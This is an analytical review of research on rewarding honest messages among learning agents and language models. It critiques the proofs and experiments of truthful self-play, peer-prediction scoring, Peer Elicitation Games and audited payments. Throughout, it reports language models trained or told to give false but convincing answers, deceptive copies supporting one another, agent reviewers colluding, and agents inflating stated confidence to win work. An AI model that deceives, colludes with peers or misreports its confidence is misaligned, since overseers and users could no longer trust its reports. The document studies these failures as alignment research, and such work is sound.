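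The proof also has a technical problem because it makes the length of the k-th step shrink faster than 1/k. Lengths of 1/k², for example, add up to about 1.64, so the parameters could never reach a target farther away than that. Standard proofs require the total length of the steps to be infinite.

When several agents learn at once, each agent's update changes the problem the others face. Mazumdar (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, constructed games in which learners avoid the equilibrium even when they start close to it. In simulations, the players settled into a cycle whose average was not an equilibrium either. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) proves more favourable results for learners that start near certain stable equilibria. It leaves deep reinforcement learning, which truthful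 self-play uses, to future work, and notes that earlier impossibility results rule out a guarantee for all games.

### The withdrawal and the published version

Ohsawa posted the first version, *Unbiased Self-Play*, on arXiv in June 2021 and withdrew it in May 2022 with the comment "Several mathematical flaws found", without identifying the flaws. Ohsawa posted a replacement in October 2022 and three further revisions in January and February 2023. The withdrawal notice concerns the earlier version, so it is not evidence against the later proof. The problems described above are in the text published at ICLR.

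A major conference accepted *Truthful Self-Play*, but acceptance does not guarantee that every step of the proof is correct. The conference's page for the paper contains no reviews, and there appears to be no published critique of the theorem or reply from Ohsawa.

### What could be repaired

The simplest repair is to apply the bonus only to messages. The program currently uses the same shaped reward to train an agent's messages, its reading of messages and its actions. It could instead use rᵢ + βbᵢ for the messages and rᵢ alone for the rest. Agents would then gain nothing by contradicting a peer, and the upper limit on β in the one-bit game would disappear. With c = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, any β above 4.5 would make a true message a better choice than a false one.

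With two agents, this change also makes part of the baseline argument correct. Both agents send messages simultaneously, so agent 1's current message cannot affect agent 2's message or agent 1's own action in that step. The subtracted term, ln π(a₁|z₂), is therefore independent of the message being trained and can serve as its baseline within that step. The score for predicting agent 2's action still changes the update, as it should. In a larger group, a message can affect how a third agent acts, and therefore the score that the program subtracts.

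A designer who wants to keep one reward for each agent could use a different subtraction. With three agents, for example, the bonuses could be

- b₁ = ln π(a₂|z₁) − ln π(a₃|z₂),
- b₂ = ln π(a₃|z₂) − ln π(a₁|z₃),
- b₃ = ln π(a₁|z₃) − ln π(a₂|z₁).

The bonuses sum to zero, and no agent's bonus is calculated from its own action. Miller and colleagues' subtraction for reports works on the same principle. Agent 1 could still gain by using its message to make agent 3 act unexpectedly, unless the program hid that message from agent 3.

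Neither repair makes rare lies easier to detect. Hiding a message from the peer who checks it, as ordinary peer prediction does, would not lower the required β in the one-bit game, because a peer that has seen nothing can only guess, and its guess contradicts a true message as often as a false one.

Other payment rules have stronger theorems for simpler settings. Feng and colleagues proved convergence for agents that report yes-or-no signals and earn only the payment. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) calculates payments from the determinant of a table of reports. Under its assumptions, truthful reporting maximises a model's expected payment whatever the others report, and learning converges to a truthful equilibrium. These guarantees cover only the payments, so if an agent could earn task reward by misleading the others, a designer would again have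 to show that the payment outweighs that gain.

Making messages honest does not resolve the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting earns each agent more even when everyone tells the truth. The designer has to change the reward for defecting, for example through contracts that fine defectors. The theorem in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* guarantees an efficient outcome only if the agents observe the full state. When agents see only part of the state, honest messages might supply the missing information. But the possibility of a fine would give agents a new reason to lie, so a scheme that combines contracts with messages would need its own proof.

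## What the truthful self-play experiments measured

Ohsawa tested truthful self-play on seven tasks from three simulated environments that Singh and colleagues had used to test IC3Net. The average score improved on every task. But three runs per task are too few to confirm most of the gains, and the experiments cannot show that honesty caused them.

### Where agents have a reason to mislead

An IC3Net agent receives the average internal state of the other agents whose gates are open. CommNet, an earlier network, has no gate, so its agents always share their internal states. Singh and colleagues trained CommNet on the average of all agents' rewards, whereas each IC3Net agent learns from its own reward.

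Ohsawa used two versions of the predator-prey game. In one, three predators on a 5-by-5 grid see only the square they occupy. In the other, five predators on a 10-by-10 grid also see the neighbouring squares. In both, the predators that have reached the prey split the reward, so the first to arrive gains by keeping the others away.

In the traffic game, up to 5, 10 or 20 cars cross one or more junctions, and each can accelerate or brake. A car loses 0.05 reward per step and 1 if it collides. It might save time by sending a false position that makes another car brake, but both cars would lose reward if they collided. Singh and colleagues treat this game as fully cooperative.

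The other two tasks come from the video game StarCraft. In the exploration task, ten medics search a map for an enemy medic and split the reward as predators do. In the combat task, ten marines fight three enemies called zealots. A marine's reward falls when it loses health and rises when an enemy it has attacked loses health, so it gains by letting the other marines take the damage. But winning brings every marine a much larger reward, which largely aligns their interests.

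Agents therefore have a strong reason to mislead one another in only three of the seven tasks: the two predator-prey games and StarCraft exploration.

### What three runs can show

The table gives the average cost and standard deviation over three runs. The cost is the group's reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Task | IC3Net without the bonus | IC3Net with the bonus | Reduction |
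|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 3 agents | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.14 | 33% |
| Predator-prey, 5 agents | 2.44 ± 0.18 | 2.34 ± 0.21 | 4% |
| Traffic, 5 cars | 4.35 ± 0.72 | 3.93 ± 1.46 | 10% |
| Traffic, 10 cars | 17.54 ± 6.44 | 12.83 ± 2.50 | 27% |
| Traffic, 20 cars | 216.31 ± 131.7 | 132.60 ± 17.91 | 39% |
| StarCraft exploration | 2.276 ± 1.427 | 1.364 ± 0.107 | 40% |
| StarCraft combat | 3.815 ± 0.392 | 1.717 ± 1.548 | 55% |

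The ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages overlap in all seven tasks except predator-prey with three agents and StarCraft combat. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the first, about 0.14 for the second, and above 0.3 for the other five. Even if the bonus did nothing, seven independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.04 or lower about a quarter of the time.

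The seven results are stronger evidence together than individually. If the bonus had no effect and each task were equally likely to favour either method, the chance of all seven favouring the bonus would be 1 in 128. But Ohsawa tried four bonus weights and reported results only for the best, β = 10. With four weights, the chance that at least one wins on all seven tasks could be as high as 1 in 32. The bonus probably helped on some tasks, but the table does not establish by how much.

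Ohsawa did not tune any other setting, so the networks without the bonus got no comparable search. The results for the other three weights would also have been informative, because according to the theorem any weight above the threshold works. If 10 is large enough, 100 should be too. A drop in performance at 100 would fit the upper limit on β derived in the previous section, but it could also happen because a larger bonus makes learning noisier.

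The scores don't seem to match the stated rewards, which makes the size of the gains hard to interpret. Under those rewards, three predators in a 20-step episode earn a positive total whenever any of them spends three steps on the prey, yet the average total is negative for every method. The scores may leave out the reward for reaching the prey or use a different scale.

Ohsawa did not calculate the global optimum for any of the tasks, so the experiments cannot show whether learning reached it.

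### Honesty or merely an open gate

Ohsawa plotted honesty for only one task, predator-prey with three agents. Honesty here is the fraction of steps in which an agent's message equals its internal state, and it rose with the bonus. A second plot shows that the bonuses average zero, as the program guarantees.

A freely composed list of 64 numbers would almost never equal the internal state exactly. But an IC3Net agent, as Singh and colleagues designed it, cannot compose a false message and can only close its gate. If Ohsawa kept this design, the plot shows how often the gate was open, and the experiment tested whether the bonus discourages silence, not whether it discourages lies.

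A designer can prevent silence without any bonus by fixing the gate open. Singh and colleagues tested this with ten predators on a 20-by-20 grid, in a version where one predator's arrival did not reduce the others' rewards. With the gate fixed open, the predators finished in 50.2 steps on average, compared with 52.4 when they learned to control it. Ohsawa's tables do not include this comparison. In the traffic game, Singh and colleagues fixed the gate open in all their tests. If Ohsawa did the same, the cars were already sharing their true states without the bonus, and it must have helped in some other way.

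The bonus may have helped by encouraging exploration. As the previous section showed, it also rewards agents for acting unpredictably, which can help them find better behaviour even if the bonus doesn't affect their messages. Ohsawa announces a comparison with a curiosity bonus, which rewards agents for exploring, but neither results table includes it. The pattern of gains doesn't suggest that honesty was the cause either. Costs fell by 4%, 33% and 40% in the three tasks where agents have a strong reason to mislead, and by 10%, 27%, 39% and 55% in the other four.

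### One network for every agent

All the agents in these experiments share the same network weights, but they are still self-interested in one sense. The training program reinforces each agent's actions and messages according to that agent's own reward, then adds the changes together. For example, suppose both agents in the first section's prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probability x. Cooperating lowers an agent's own expected reward by 1 + x and raises the other's by 4 − x. An update based on welfare would include both effects and increase cooperation. The program's update includes only the effect on the agent's own reward, so the shared network learns to defect.

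But an agent that shares weights with the others cannot learn to lie alone. If a lie earns one predator more reward, the update makes every predator more likely to lie and also changes how they all read messages. An agent with its own network could go on lying to partners that still believed it. Honesty is an equilibrium only if no agent would gain by changing its behavior alone, and training with shared weights never tests whether that is true.

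Sharing weights can also change how much agents cooperate, even when the rewards stay the same. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) studied 900 agents that played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. When all the agents shared one network, cooperation collapsed as exploration increased. Dividing the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, consistently reduced the collapse. These agents used Q-learning and sent no messages, so the result may not carry over to truthful self-play, but it suggests that a method tested only with shared weights may behave differently without them.

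### Earlier and later results

The original IC3Net results cannot confirm Ohsawa's scores, because Singh and colleagues instead measured the number of steps, the percentage of episodes without a collision and the percentage of wins. Their rewards also differed from Ohsawa's. A car lost 10 in a collision instead of 1, and in the main predator-prey tests, a predator's reward did not depend on how many others had arrived. The published IC3Net code also uses a larger network and episodes of up to 80 steps, while Ohsawa lists a single length of 20.

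The two papers rank IC3Net and CommNet differently in StarCraft exploration. In Singh and colleagues' tests, IC3Net agents found the enemy in 64.2% of episodes, compared with 9.2% for CommNet. In Ohsawa's tests, CommNet had the lower cost, 1.592 compared with 2.276. Ohsawa attributes IC3Net's higher cost to its ability to hide information, but IC3Net's standard deviation of 1.427 is large enough that the difference could be due to chance. Truthful self-play reduced the cost by 40% relative to IC3Net, but by only 14% relative to CommNet.

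Ohsawa's cars also appear to have driven much worse than the earlier ones. In the hardest traffic game, the group's delay penalties can total at most 60 within the 60-step limit that Singh and colleagues used. If Ohsawa's scores follow the stated rewards, the total penalty of 132.60 with the bonus implies more than 70 collision penalties per episode. Singh and colleagues' IC3Net agents completed 72.4% of episodes at this difficulty without a collision.

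There appears to be no published replication of the truthful self-play results, and no later study that trains agents with the same bonus. IC3Net has also proved hard to reproduce. In *When to Communicate*, Kaman (2026) trained it five times on each of two predator-prey grids, using settings intended to match the original. The agents needed 27.2 steps on the 10-by-10 grid and 75.3 on the 20-by-20 grid. Singh and colleagues had originally reported 13.0 and 52.4 for IC3Net, and 28.1 and 75.0 for agents that could not communicate. Kaman attributes the gap between the two IC3Net results on the larger grid to tuning that the original paper did not report. On the smaller grid, the two results differ by more, in relative terms, than most methods in Ohsawa's tables differ from each other.

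Other researchers still use IC3Net for comparison, but not to study honesty. *IntNet* (2026) tests it on simulated self-driving cars, which reached their destinations 70.7% of the time at an intersection but 10.5% of the time when merging lanes. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) uses predator-prey and traffic games to study communication with limited bandwidth. Its versions of the games were fully cooperative, and IC3Net's gate stayed effectively open. Results in this research also often vary widely between runs. In a hard predator-prey game, *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) reports an average improvement of 49.9% for one network, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

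### An experiment that would test the theorem

Ohsawa's one-bit game would allow a much more decisive test, because its best outcome is known and the agents can be very simple. Each agent would need only a few adjustable probabilities, such as how often it sends a true message, gives the right answer and believes its partner. Baumann and colleagues tested their planner on similar agents, with one number controlling how often each agent cooperated. The two agents in the new test would learn separately, with no shared parameters. They would not need a shared scoring network either, because the game's simple loss does not use one.

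The theorem and the calculation in the previous section make different predictions for this game. The table assumes c = 0.5, a bonus equal to the full difference between the agents' losses, and informed agents that must send either 0 or 1.

| Chance of seeing the state (λ) | β | Ohsawa's prediction | Prediction when agents can also change their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | No guarantee | Lying pays |
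| 0.5 | 1 | Global optimum | Honest messages and correct answers are stable |
| 0.5 | 5 | Global optimum | Wrong answers pay |
| 0.1 | 10 | Global optimum | Wrong answers pay |

The calculation would be wrong if agents reached the optimum in the last two rows. Otherwise, larger weights could not make the theorem hold.

The agents should start honest in some runs, dishonest in others and random in the rest, because learning can reinforce whatever they do first, as it does in the convergence proof by Feng and colleagues. The results should also show how often runs end in honesty, since an average could hide failed runs.

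Control bonuses would show whether honesty causes any improvement. The first control could score messages from a different round, whose state was independent of the current round's state. This bonus would be of similar size and would still sum to zero, but it would give agents no reason to be honest. A second control could reward unpredictable actions directly. A third group could receive the truthful bonus only for messages, as the repair in the previous section suggests. If the first two controls raised welfare as much as the full bonus does, honesty would not be the explanation.

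After training, the experimenter could hold one agent's policy fixed and train a new partner against it. If the new partner earned more by lying, honesty would not be an equilibrium, even if the original pair had learned to tell the truth.

The same comparisons could then move to predator-prey with a split reward, where agents would need to be able to send false messages as well as stay silent. Separate networks would require a different scoring method, because one agent's internal state may have no meaning in another agent's network. The program could instead train a forecaster to predict actions from messages. The test would also need many more runs. If results varied as much as in the ten-car traffic game, it would take about 18 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one Ohsawa reported.

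## Peer prediction as a training reward for language models

Truthful self-play scores a message by how well it predicts another agent's action, and requires the agents to share a network. A language model can instead estimate how likely one written answer is given another, so the answers can come from different models and concern any subject. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used such estimates in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* to evaluate language models and train one. They wanted a method for models so capable that no available judge can reliably check their answers.

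### Scoring one answer by what it reveals about another

Several participant models answer the same question. A program then goes through every combination of three roles:

- The source is the participant that earns the score.
- The target is the participant whose answer the program tries to predict.
- The expert is a separate model, usually a small one, that makes the prediction.

The expert reads three earlier questions with the source's and the target's answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer to it. The program then looks up the log-probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual answer. It repeats the calculation without showing the expert anything from the source. If Aₛ and Aₜ are the two answers, the source earns

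ln P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln P(Aₜ),

added up over all targets and experts. Like the subtracted term in VCG, the second term does not affect which answer is best for the source.

In one example, three participants, Eve, Ruth and Grace, answer a legal question about when the best evidence rule does not apply. Eve's answer is nonsense involving a mind-reading specialist. Given Eve's answer, the log-probability of another participant's answer falls from −309.0 to −325.4, which lowers her score by 16.4. The total scores are −16.7 for Eve, 34.9 for Ruth and 33.8 for Grace. Ruth gave one of the listed exceptions, and Grace chose "all of the above", which appears to be correct. The scoring therefore ranked Eve's answer last but placed Ruth's partial answer slightly above Grace's complete one.

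In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues explain the intuition with a puzzle from a 1982 SAT exam, which asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, though the obvious one is 3. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, but someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to expect others to say 4.

The formula does not capture this difference. By Bayes' rule, the score equals ln [P(Aₛ, Aₜ) / (P(Aₛ)P(Aₜ))], which stays the same if source and target swap roles. An expert with consistent probabilities would therefore give two participants equal credit for predicting each other, even if one knew much more. Real experts are inconsistent. In the legal example, Ruth's answer made Eve's easier to predict, but Eve's made Ruth's harder to predict. The program also counts how well each answer predicts itself,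 a term that the proofs leave out. With three or more participants, a well-informed one can earn more even in theory, because its answer reveals something about more of the others. With only two, any success at telling them apart depends on the particular behavior of small language models.

### What the two theorems assume

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they assign the same probability to every combination of answers the participants might privately believe. An honest participant states the answer it believes. As in the original peer-prediction method, honesty is a best response if everyone else, including the experts, is honest. The theorem also rules out any equilibrium with a higher expected score than the honest one. At an equilibrium, the expected score is the mutual information between two answers, which measures how much one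 reveals about the other. Distorting or withholding an answer can lower the mutual information but cannot raise it.

The second claim, which appears to make uninformative equilibria unattractive, depends on what the expert knows. We can see this with the two rescuers whose signals are each right 80% of the time, counting only how well each predicts the other.

| Rescuers' reports | Score if the expert assumes honesty | Score if the expert knows their strategy |
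|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Both always report 1 | 0.31 | 0 |

The theorem treats experts as players whose predictions must be best responses, so it covers only the last column. In the experiments, the expert's weights stayed fixed, so the expert could detect a repeated pattern only from the three earlier answers in its prompt. Participants that coordinated might therefore have earned more than honest ones.

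The theorem also states that honesty gives the experts their highest payoff, but its proof does not show this. Experts earn more for accurate predictions, so they would earn most if every participant always gave the same answer. This doesn't affect the experiments, which did not train the experts, but Qiu and colleagues suggest using these payoffs as a training reward if small models become untrustworthy.

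Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior. The second theorem therefore lets each of n participants and m experts have its own, drawn independently from one population. It assumes two limits: I₀ on how strongly two answers can be associated under any prior, and L₀ on how far two priors can disagree about an answer's log-probability. Suppose

m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) · ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

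where |A| is the number of possible answers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no agent can expect to gain more than ε by departing from honesty. A lie tailored to one listener's beliefs has little effect on the average over a large and varied group.

The theorem requires very large groups. With I₀ + L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a question with four possible answers needs about 720 participants and 720 experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,024 characters, it needs about 800,000 of each. The proof also contains a version of the bound with ε² in place of ε, which would require even larger groups. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover it, though the theorem does give a reason to prefer larger groups.

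Neither theorem guarantees correct answers. A model that honestly states a false belief is truthful in this sense, and its answer can score as well as a correct one if the other models share the belief.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law, and rewrote them to require free-form answers. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and one copy was told to give false but convincing answers. The expert was SmolLM, with 135 million parameters. The researchers computed the scores without the known solutions, which they used only afterwards to measure accuracy.

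The researchers first fine-tuned the 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it using direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 120,000 pairs, each containing a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The accuracies printed on the paper's graph appear to be those of the peer-prediction runs, and the original model's was 50.80%.

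| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy after it | Accuracy after 6,400 repair steps | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 43.23% | 54% |

The paper describes this as recovering most of the drop, which is generous for a recovery of between half and three-fifths. Longer training would probably not have closed the gap, because accuracy barely changed over the last 3,200 steps in any of the three runs. Still, peer prediction recovered more of the drop than the usual alternative, in which a language model chooses the training pairs by grading each answer from 1 to 10. This was true even when the judge was a 7B model, about fifty times the size of the expert.

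The experiment shows that the scores separated better answers from worse ones well enough to be useful, but not how they did so. Three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model, so a score that favoured the most typical answer would also have favoured honest ones. Qiu and colleagues checked this explanation when the scores were used for evaluation, with models from different families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and small experts still detected deception well. They don't report the same check for training. The repair may also have worked largely by restoring the model's earlier habits, since peer-prediction training had little effect on a model that had not been made deceptive.

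This training is a limited test of the claim that honesty is an equilibrium. It put little optimisation pressure on the score, though the paper takes the result to suggest that the score withstands such pressure. The program scored a fixed set of answers once, and the model learned from those pairs. Because the model couldn't write new answers and adjust them in response to their scores, it had little opportunity to discover a false answer that the expert would reward. The other participants didn't learn at all. Feng and colleagues point out that peer prediction's equilibrium results assume Bayesian agents, and a model trained on fixed pairs need not behave like one.

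A direct test would let one model generate new answers and learn from them over many rounds while the others stayed honest. If its score kept rising while its accuracy fell, it would have found a profitable deviation. A second test would train all the participants at once and could show whether they drift towards answers that are easy to predict. The slides list training participants and experts together as future work.

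Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, trained three small models together for five rounds. The models answer a mathematics question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. A peer-prediction score measures how much each earlier answer helps the model that wrote it predict the reference. The score determines only the size of the update and is not used as a reward. A higher score means a smaller update. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks, with no labelled answers.

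The reason this works is less clear than the paper suggests. Each update makes the model's own answer more likely, and the largest updates go to the answers that are least informative about the reference. Maximising the score would require giving the largest updates to the most informative answers. The gains are therefore evidence that small models can learn from one another's answers, but not that a peer-prediction reward makes them honest.

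### Larger experts and deceptive majorities

Qiu and colleagues often found that a more capable expert gave worse scores. In one test, with participants ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, they calculated the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
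| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7B expert, correct answers scored lower on average than incorrect ones, whereas a judge's grades were most useful at that size. Qiu and colleagues explain that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, which accounts for small correlations but not for a negative one.

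They explain the advantage of small experts by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps and dishonest testimony hurts much more than with a capable juror, who can work out the answer alone. In their main tests, peer prediction remained effective when participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, whereas judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. The same pattern appeared with a model that had not been told to deceive but had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

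Size does not reliably predict which expert will work, however. In another test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. A 360M expert gave the honest copy of a 3B model the higher score on 80% of questions. But a 7B expert did equally well with copies of a 1.5B model, and a 3B expert scored the honest copy of a 7B model higher only 44% of the time, which is below chance. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers. This step is practically necessary because a poor choice of expert can reverse the ranking, so the method still needs some trusted labels.

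The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. When the researchers averaged both measures by subject, it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These figures compare models of different sizes, so a high correlation may partly reflect that larger models did better on both measures. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models disagree less about what to expect in scientific subjects, which would bring those subjects closer to the theorems' assumptions.

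Another risk is that deceptive participants support one another. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7B expert, a single deceptive copy scored less than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored more. With a 360M expert, honest participants still scored more when half the participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Even then, a participant that switched from deception to honesty while the others stayed the same usually raised its score.

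These participants did not plan together. Each was separately instructed to deceive, and their false answers were similar enough to predict one another. Models that agreed on a story in advance would probably be harder to catch. The theorems do not cover this case, since they consider only one participant changing its behaviour at a time. The slides propose large, varied groups as a defence against collusion and against a participant withholding something only it knows, but describe this as a heuristic and not a robust solution.

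### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a calculation instead of the expert. One model, the generator, answers questions. Three others, the discriminators, separately mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and each discriminator's reward depends on the others' marks.

To calculate the reward for a pair of discriminators, the program splits a batch of questions in half. For each half, it fills in a two-by-two table of how often both marked "correct", how often both marked "incorrect", and how often they differed in each direction. Each table's determinant is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. The reward is the first determinant multiplied by the second. A discriminator that always gives the same mark leaves a row or column of zeros in each table, so both determinants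 are zero and it gets no reward.

Suppose a discriminator misreports with probability a when it believes an answer is correct, and with probability b when it believes the answer is incorrect. This multiplies each expected determinant by 1 − a − b, so the discriminator's expected reward is proportional to (1 − a − b)². Misreporting a tenth of the time in both cases reduces the expected reward to 64% of its maximum. Honest reporting earns the maximum whatever the peers do, but so does reversing every report. The uninformative equilibrium also remains, as it does under the multi-task reward, and its expected reward is zero.

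The discriminators learn by repeatedly raising the probability of marks that increase the payment. The paper proves that their policies converge to a unique, truthful equilibrium. The proof assumes that they start close to honesty and that the payment is concave in the policy there. The formula above contradicts both the uniqueness and the concavity. Complete reversal is another equilibrium. The formula also contains a square, which makes the payment convex when a discriminator uses the same strategy on every question, as the paper assumes elsewhere.

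A simpler argument still supports part of the conclusion. As long as a + b is below 1 and some peer is informative, lowering either probability of misreporting raises the payment. A discriminator that starts with a + b below 1 therefore has an incentive to become fully honest, while one that starts with a + b above 1 has an incentive to reverse all its marks.

In the experiments, discriminators of about 7 billion parameters made ten updates on batches of eight questions. The updates changed the probabilities of the discriminators' marks but not the models' weights. The table compares the accuracy of majority votes.

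| Benchmark | Discriminators before the updates | Best other method | After the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 84.2% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 70.7% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 50.8% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 9.2% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on the middle two benchmarks are large. On GPQA, even the improved accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

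The theory does not predict these gains. It assumes that each discriminator has a fixed private judgement and that learning changes only whether it reports that judgement, so an honest discriminator should be only as accurate as its judgement. Yet one discriminator's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57% to 86%, and all three finished within about a point of each other. It is unlikely that this discriminator had been misreporting correct judgements on more than a quarter of the questions. The updates more probably moved each discriminator towards its peers' judgements, which improves accuracy when the peers are usually right. However, the discriminators would earn the same reward for agreeing on a wrong answer as for agreeing on a correct one.

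### When a program can calculate what a message is worth

These difficulties arise because nobody checks the answers against the facts. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) train models on a task where the program has access to every fact. Two to four agents must choose which of four options has the highest total across five ratings, each −1, 0 or +1. Each agent sees only some of the ratings and has to share them or ask for others.

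For each agent, the program works out which complete tables fit what the agent has seen and heard, then uses them to calculate the probability that each option is best. It then calculates the team's surprisal, which is the sum over agents of −log₂ of each agent's probability for the correct option. A message is worth the amount by which it lowers this sum. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each listener's surprisal falls by one bit, so the message is worth two bits. Repeating what everyone knows is worth nothing. A question is worth as much as a truthful reply would be, if a teammate knows the answer.

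A lie can also move listeners towards the correct option, so the reward penalizes invented ratings and requires that a statement be true and that the speaker have evidence for it. Peer prediction cannot impose these conditions because it can compare a report only with other reports.

The program doesn't penalise a true rating that temporarily misleads the team, such as the best option's one poor rating. This is fair to honest speakers, but it means that gains and losses no longer cancel, which is what protects potential-based bonuses. If surprisal rises from 4 bits to 5 and then falls to 2, the rewards add up to 3 although surprisal has fallen by only 2 bits overall. Agents could get more reward by sharing misleading facts first. A small penalty for each statement discourages repetition but does not remove this incentive.

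Chen and colleagues trained three models this way and tested them on seven unfamiliar tasks, such as combining facts from separate documents. A comparison group trained in the same environment but received a reward only for the team's final result. The table shows the sum of the seven scores, out of a maximum of 700.

| Model | Before training | Reward for the final result | Reward for information |
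|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.6 | 363.7 | 384.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.2 | 334.9 | 357.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 208.0 | 211.1 | 235.9 |

Every model improved on every task, although some gains were small. The trained models also shared more information. On a task that requires pooling private facts, the 8B model disclosed 74.3% of them, up from 68.5% before training. But across three of the tasks, the share of conversations in which an agent withheld useful information did not fall (18.5% before and 18.7% after).

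The agents in this study had the same goal, so they had no reason to lie, and a single network controlled them all. The experiment therefore concerns learning to communicate usefully rather than resisting a temptation to mislead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward requires a complete set of known facts, which open-ended tasks do not provide.

Checking evidence can help even when agents tend to cover for each other. *PROVE* (2026) trained language model agents, which reviewed one another's work, to withhold approval unless they had the evidence the rules required. In sequences of ten episodes that the agents had not trained on, collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how often they completed their tasks. The training used fewer than 200 interactions and left the agents' memory and the incentives in the environment unchanged. Like the reward for information,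 this method depends on verifiable evidence, whereas peer prediction is meant to work without it.

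## Language model agents paid for honest reports

The methods in the previous section change a model's weights, but many developers use models that other companies have trained and can only describe a payment rule in the prompt. The rule then works only if the agent can tell which report earns the highest payment and tries to earn it. *PROVE*, which kept agents honest by rewarding evidence instead of outcomes during training, relies less on either condition.

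### When a confident report wins the work

Suppose a coordinator has time to read one document, and two search agents each offer one. Each agent reports the probability that its document is relevant, and the coordinator reads the document with the higher report. Agent 1 believes that its document is relevant with probability 0.60, and agent 2 honestly reports 0.65. The coordinator later checks both documents and pays each agent a Brier score, a version of the quadratic rule:

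1 − (r − y)²,

where r is the report and y is 1 for a relevant document and 0 otherwise. A report that differs from the agent's belief by d lowers its expected score by d².

If agent 1 reports 0.70 instead of 0.60, it loses 0.01 in score but wins the place. If the place is worth 1 to the agent, it gains 0.99 by lying, because the score, though still proper, is no longer its only reward.

A larger weight on the score doesn't solve the problem. With weight η and a place worth b, a lie of size d that wins the place raises the agent's total reward whenever b > ηd². Agent 1 needs to add only slightly more than 0.05 to its report, so η would have to be about 400 to deter it. If agent 2 had reported 0.61, η would have to be about 10,000. Small lies also drew small penalties in truthful self-play, but the gain there could shrink along with the lie, whereas here the smallest exaggeration that crosses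 the cutoff gains the full value of the place.

Agent 2 has the same incentive. Even claiming certainty would lower agent 1's score by only 0.16, so both agents may end up claiming near certainty, and the coordinator could not tell from their claims which document is better.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether language models behave this way. Six agents, using two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each offered search results for 200 queries, and a coordinator chose two agents per query. The researchers fixed each agent's results and initial confidence, then asked for a final report under different payment rules. When the only reward was being chosen, average stated confidence was 0.218 higher than when agents were simply asked again. Of the agents whose initial confidence was too low to be chosen, 95.8% then reported confidence above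 the cutoff. Adding a Brier score of matching size reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of these agents still crossed the cutoff.

The score reduced lying more than the incentives can explain. Being chosen was worth 1, and with η = 1 the penalty for exaggerating could not exceed 1, so a perfectly self-interested agent would have crossed the cutoff almost whenever it could. In a second test, the models received the other agents' reports and a table of the expected payoff from every permitted report. Under the same rule, the share crossing the cutoff was then 75.3%. The models may have lied less in the first test partly because they had not worked out how much a lie would earn.

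### Paying for checked results

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment called audited pivot scoring, which has four parts:

- The coordinator subtracts the benefit of being chosen.
- It charges the agent for the value that the others lose because of it, as VCG does.
- It credits a chosen agent with the value of its place if an audit finds its document relevant.
- It adds the Brier score, also based on the audit.

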